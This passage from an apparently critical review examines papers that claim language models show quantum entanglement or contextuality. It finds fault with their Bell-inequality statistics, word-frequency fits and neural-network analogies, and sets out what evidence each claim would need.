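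The reply is mathematically sound, but it lets the model fit any answers, so fitting the observed ones does not support the model. For any state of two qubits and any four probabilities that add up to one, there is a joint measurement whose results have those probabilities. A researcher who can choose a new joint measurement for each question can therefore fit every possible set of answers, including the fixed list above, even with an unentangled state.

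Their other argument, from work by Itamar Pitowsky, is that a value above 2 rules out a single classical probability distribution over all four choices. That is true, but the marginal probabilities already rule it out, because the probability of choosing "tiger" over "cat" is 86 percent with one pair of sounds and 23 percent with the other. An ordinary probability model handles this by treating the choice of animal as two variables, one for each pair of sounds.

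### Ambiguous words and assigned roles

In *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025) tested how language models interpret ambiguous words. They put two such words, such as "trunk" and "bow", in a short sentence and asked two simulated readers, Alice and Bob, what each word meant. Each reader was a model chosen at random from a pool that included versions of Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and GPT. Each reader's setting was a role, such as surgeon or bus driver, meant to steer it towards different meanings. Another model call then assigned each interpretation to one of two listed meanings, scored 1 and −1. If the interpretation fitted neither, the reader had to try again.

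The researchers ran the experiment eight times:

| Trials | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of S | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.44 | 2.32 | 2.0 | 2.33 | 1.83 |

Agostino and colleagues describe several of these values as significant violations but give no standard errors. The value of 2.8, which they compare with the quantum maximum, comes from only five trials. The run with the most trials gave a value below 2, and the average of all eight runs, weighted by number of trials, is 1.98.

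It is also unclear how any run could have exceeded 2. According to the paper, each trial produces one set of scores for each of the four roles, and the researchers calculate S by comparing these sets. Each word in a trial therefore has four fixed scores, a, a′, b and b′, and with fixed scores the sum is always 2 or −2. Averaging over words and trials can't produce a value above 2. The higher values must come from something the description leaves out, perhaps new answers for each pair of roles. In that case, the standard error of S for five trials would be between 0.5 and 0.8, so chance could easily explain a value of 2.8.

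Agostino and colleagues warn that marginals often change in experiments of this kind, citing Dzhafarov, and that this could produce high values without true contextuality. But they don't report the marginals, and they conclude that the experiment "confirmed" that meaning depends on the observer. That may well be true of ambiguous words, since a surgeon and a bus driver can understand the same word differently, but explaining it doesn't require quantum probability.

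### Contextual answers without entanglement

Answers are contextual in the technical sense when fixed answers can't explain them, even after a correction for changing marginals. Kin Ian Lo, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Shane Mansfield tested the language model BERT for contextuality in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*. They built sentences around an ambiguous reference, filled them with words from the Simple English Wikipedia and used BERT's probabilities for the possible readings. They applied two criteria that include the correction, one from a mathematical approach called sheaf theory and the other from Dzhafarov and Kujala's framework. They found 77,118 contextual cases under the first criterion and 36,938,948 under the second.

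This is better evidence of contextuality than an uncorrected S, because the test accounts for the influence of one choice on the other. However, one criterion gives almost 500 times as many contextual cases as the other. Lo and colleagues also found that contextuality was related to the distance between BERT's vectors for the words involved, and that contextual cases came from words with similar meanings. This suggests that the ordinary geometry of word vectors explains the contextuality.

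Even a perfect score on a corrected test doesn't require entanglement. A program that receives both settings can get one by flipping a coin. If the settings are A and B, it gives opposite answers, and the coin decides which side gets 1. For the other three pairs, it gives the same answer on both sides, and the coin decides whether that answer is 1 or −1. Each side's answer is then 1 exactly half the time, whatever the other setting is, so the marginals never change, there is nothing to correct, and S is 4. The program uses one setting to decide the other side's answer, but this has no effect on the marginals.

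### Three conclusions that need different evidence

The claim that a language model "shows quantum entanglement" can mean that quantum probability describes its answers, that its answers are contextual, or that its hidden layers contain entangled states.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum probability describes the answers | A model fixed in advance predicts answers to new questions better than an ordinary probability model with as many adjustable numbers | Aerts and colleagues fit answers they already have, with joint measurements that could fit any answers |
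| The answers are contextual | S exceeds the corrected limit over many independent runs | The animal data fail this test, and Agostino and colleagues don't report the marginals. Lo and colleagues report many cases in BERT |
| The hidden layers contain entangled states | The hardware holds a quantum state whose parts one can measure separately, and the parts violate the inequality while isolated from each other | None |

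The first conclusion could be useful even if the others are false. For example, if people or models answer differently depending on the order of two questions, a quantum probability model might predict the size of the effect with few adjustable parameters. Its success would show that the equations fit the answers, but would give no evidence about what produced them.

The third conclusion conflicts with how ordinary hardware stores activations. A researcher can copy an activation vector to a file and run the model again from the copy, but quantum mechanics forbids any general procedure for copying an unknown quantum state.

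Answers about horses and cats also can't be used to test a milder version of the third conclusion, that the activations form a grid that doesn't factor.

### Word frequencies and the statistics of photons

Aerts and colleagues also argue from the frequency of words in stories. They asked Gemini for a story about Winnie-the-Pooh and ranked its 822 different words by how often they occurred. They then gave the word at rank i an "energy" of (i − 1)^0.8, choosing the exponent that gave the best fit. The most common word, "a", therefore has energy 0, and the next, "the", has energy 1.

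The Bose–Einstein distribution describes how particles such as photons spread over energy levels, and the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution does the same for classical particles. Aerts and colleagues fitted both to the story's 2,861 words. "A" occurs 132 times and "the" 98 times. The Bose–Einstein curve predicts 185 and 103, and the Maxwell–Boltzmann curve predicts 23 for each. Aerts and colleagues take the better fit of the Bose–Einstein curve as a sign of non-classical structure.

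The difference comes from the shapes of the two curves. The Maxwell–Boltzmann curve falls exponentially. With the fitted constants, the Bose–Einstein count for common words is very close to 236/(E + 1.3), where E is the energy, so it falls roughly in inverse proportion to rank. Linguists have long known that word frequencies follow this pattern, which is called Zipf's law. Many ordinary processes produce a similar pattern, including typing at random and counting the strings between spaces as words. The fit therefore shows that the story has a typical distribution of word frequencies.

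Bose–Einstein statistics don't imply entanglement in physics either. Light in thermal equilibrium follows them even though its different frequencies are unentangled.

### Arguments from resemblance

Other authors argue from how the network works rather than from its answers. Patrascu (2022), in *Are classical neural networks quantum?*, notes that networks compute weighted sums, as quantum mechanics does, and that their outputs are often probabilities. He sees entanglement in training, when backpropagation carries the network's error back through the layers to adjust every weight. In his view, this gives each part information about the whole that nobody can recover from the parts separately.

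His own example is a chain of one input neuron, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. If the chain has no nonlinear functions and is trained to reproduce its input, its two weights have to multiply to 1. One training run might end with the weights 2 and 0.5, and another with 4 and 0.25. Training does link the weights, since either one can be calculated from the other. But after each run both weights have definite values, and those two numbers describe the pair completely. Over many runs the weights are correlated in the same way as the qubits from the coin-flipping machine, whose states are separable.

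Patrascu concedes that ordinary networks lack the Born rule, which turns amplitudes into probabilities, and concludes that they seem to contain quantum mechanics without this one axiom. But without the rule, the theory predicts no measurement results, and those results distinguish entanglement from ordinary correlation. He also correctly says that dimensions multiply when quantum systems are combined but add when two groups of neurons are combined.

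His second preprint is titled *Experimental verification of the quantum nature of a neural network* (Patrascu, 2022), but its abstract only suggests a possible experiment. Patrascu argues that a system can be quantum because of the rules it follows, even if its components are classical. He compares a network's weighted sums to a quantum gate that creates superpositions, and its loss function to the controlled-NOT gate, which can entangle two qubits. The loss function comparison is weak because a controlled-NOT is reversible, whereas a loss function reduces many numbers to one, and the original numbers can't be recovered from the result.

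He proposes testing whether a physical network can entangle particles that it receives as input. A positive result would show that the device interacts with particles in a quantum way. That result wouldn't apply to a language model, which receives and returns numbers.

Laine (2025), in *Semantic Wave Functions*, is more cautious and calls the parallels "analogies, not literal physical equivalences". He treats each word in a model's vocabulary as a quantum state and a text as a superposition of such states. In one example, a model has to choose "heads" or "tails" at random. It gives each answer about half the time, and he writes this as a superposition with equal weights. A fair coin gives the same results, so the example can't be used to distinguish a superposition from a random choice.

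A better test would look for interference. When a particle can reach a screen through either of two slits, the probability that it arrives at a given point isn't the sum of the probabilities for each slit alone. The difference depends on the phases of the two amplitudes. Word embeddings are lists of real numbers without phases, so Laine adds phases. He assumes that the phase difference between two meanings is proportional to the angle between their vectors, and derives an interference term that depends on that angle. He therefore assumes the interference rather than finding it in the embeddings. To test this assumption, one could estimate the constant of proportionality from some texts and use it to predict a language model's answers about others.

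Some of Laine's measurements also fit the analogy badly. The states in a quantum basis are normally at right angles, but he reports a cosine similarity of 0.97 between "no" and "No", and 0.80 between "no" and "mono". He treats these as distinct states because the values are below 1. In quantum mechanics, states with a similarity of 0.97 are very hard to tell apart.

William Benzon, who has described word meaning as entanglement in blog posts, defends the analogy as a guide to intuition. That use is reasonable. The analogy may remind people that "bank" has no single meaning until other words supply a context, and it may suggest experiments, though it can't also serve as evidence for their results. Spreeuw defended his comparison between light beams and entangled particles in the same way, but he also specified where it failed. Anyone applying the analogy to word meaning would have to add that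 context works by ordinary influence, since a reader or a model processes "river" and "bank" together.

### What a model of "mental entanglement" requires

Khrennikov and Yamada (2025), in *Quantum-like representation of neuronal networks' activity*, propose a model of the brain in which the difference between adding and multiplying dimensions is central. They build their networks from classical circuits that oscillate at random, and don't claim that the brain is a quantum computer. Each circuit contributes one complex number. From these numbers they calculate a table of how strongly each pair of circuits varies together, then scale it so that its diagonal adds up to one. The scaled table has the mathematical form of a density matrix.

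Suppose one network has three circuits and another has four. Side by side, they have seven circuits and a 7 × 7 table, even if they are connected. A joint quantum system with parts of dimension 3 and 4 needs a 12 × 12 table. Khrennikov and Yamada conclude that the side-by-side network, a direct sum, can't generate entanglement. They suggest that the brain would need 12 compound circuits, one for each pair, with a channel between the two members of each pair that might be nerve fibres, electromagnetic fields or chemical signals.

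They describe a second route, which starts from a single network with 12 circuits and labels each circuit with a pair of numbers. The numbers are the results of two observations that can be made together, the first with three possible results and the second with four. The same circuits could also be labelled using observations with two and six possible results, so the parts are "virtual" and don't correspond to separate regions of the brain. As with the Bell states that Zanardi and colleagues relabelled, the available measurements have to justify the division.

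In this model, two circuits that oscillate in opposition can count as "entangled". Suppose four circuits are labelled ++, +−, −+ and −−, and only +− and −+ are active. If their oscillations are always exactly opposite, the table is the density matrix of the entangled state (+− minus −+)/√2. Khrennikov and Yamada acknowledge that this is physically a classical correlation. They argue that the quantum description adds something only if each side also has measurements that can't be made together, and that finding such measurements in the brain is the main experimental problem. They consider detecting entangled states between two separate networks far out of reach.

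The model is speculative, but it is specific enough for critics to check. The analogous step in a language model would be to find one unit for each pair of units in two parts of the network. Two groups of neurons in a layer don't meet this requirement, because their activations are just listed together. Attention comes closer, since a transformer calculates one weight for each pair of positions in a text. But it uses these weights to add up vectors, and a researcher would still have to identify separate measurements for the two positions, including some that can't be made together. The activations don't provide such measurements, because a researcher can read them all at once.
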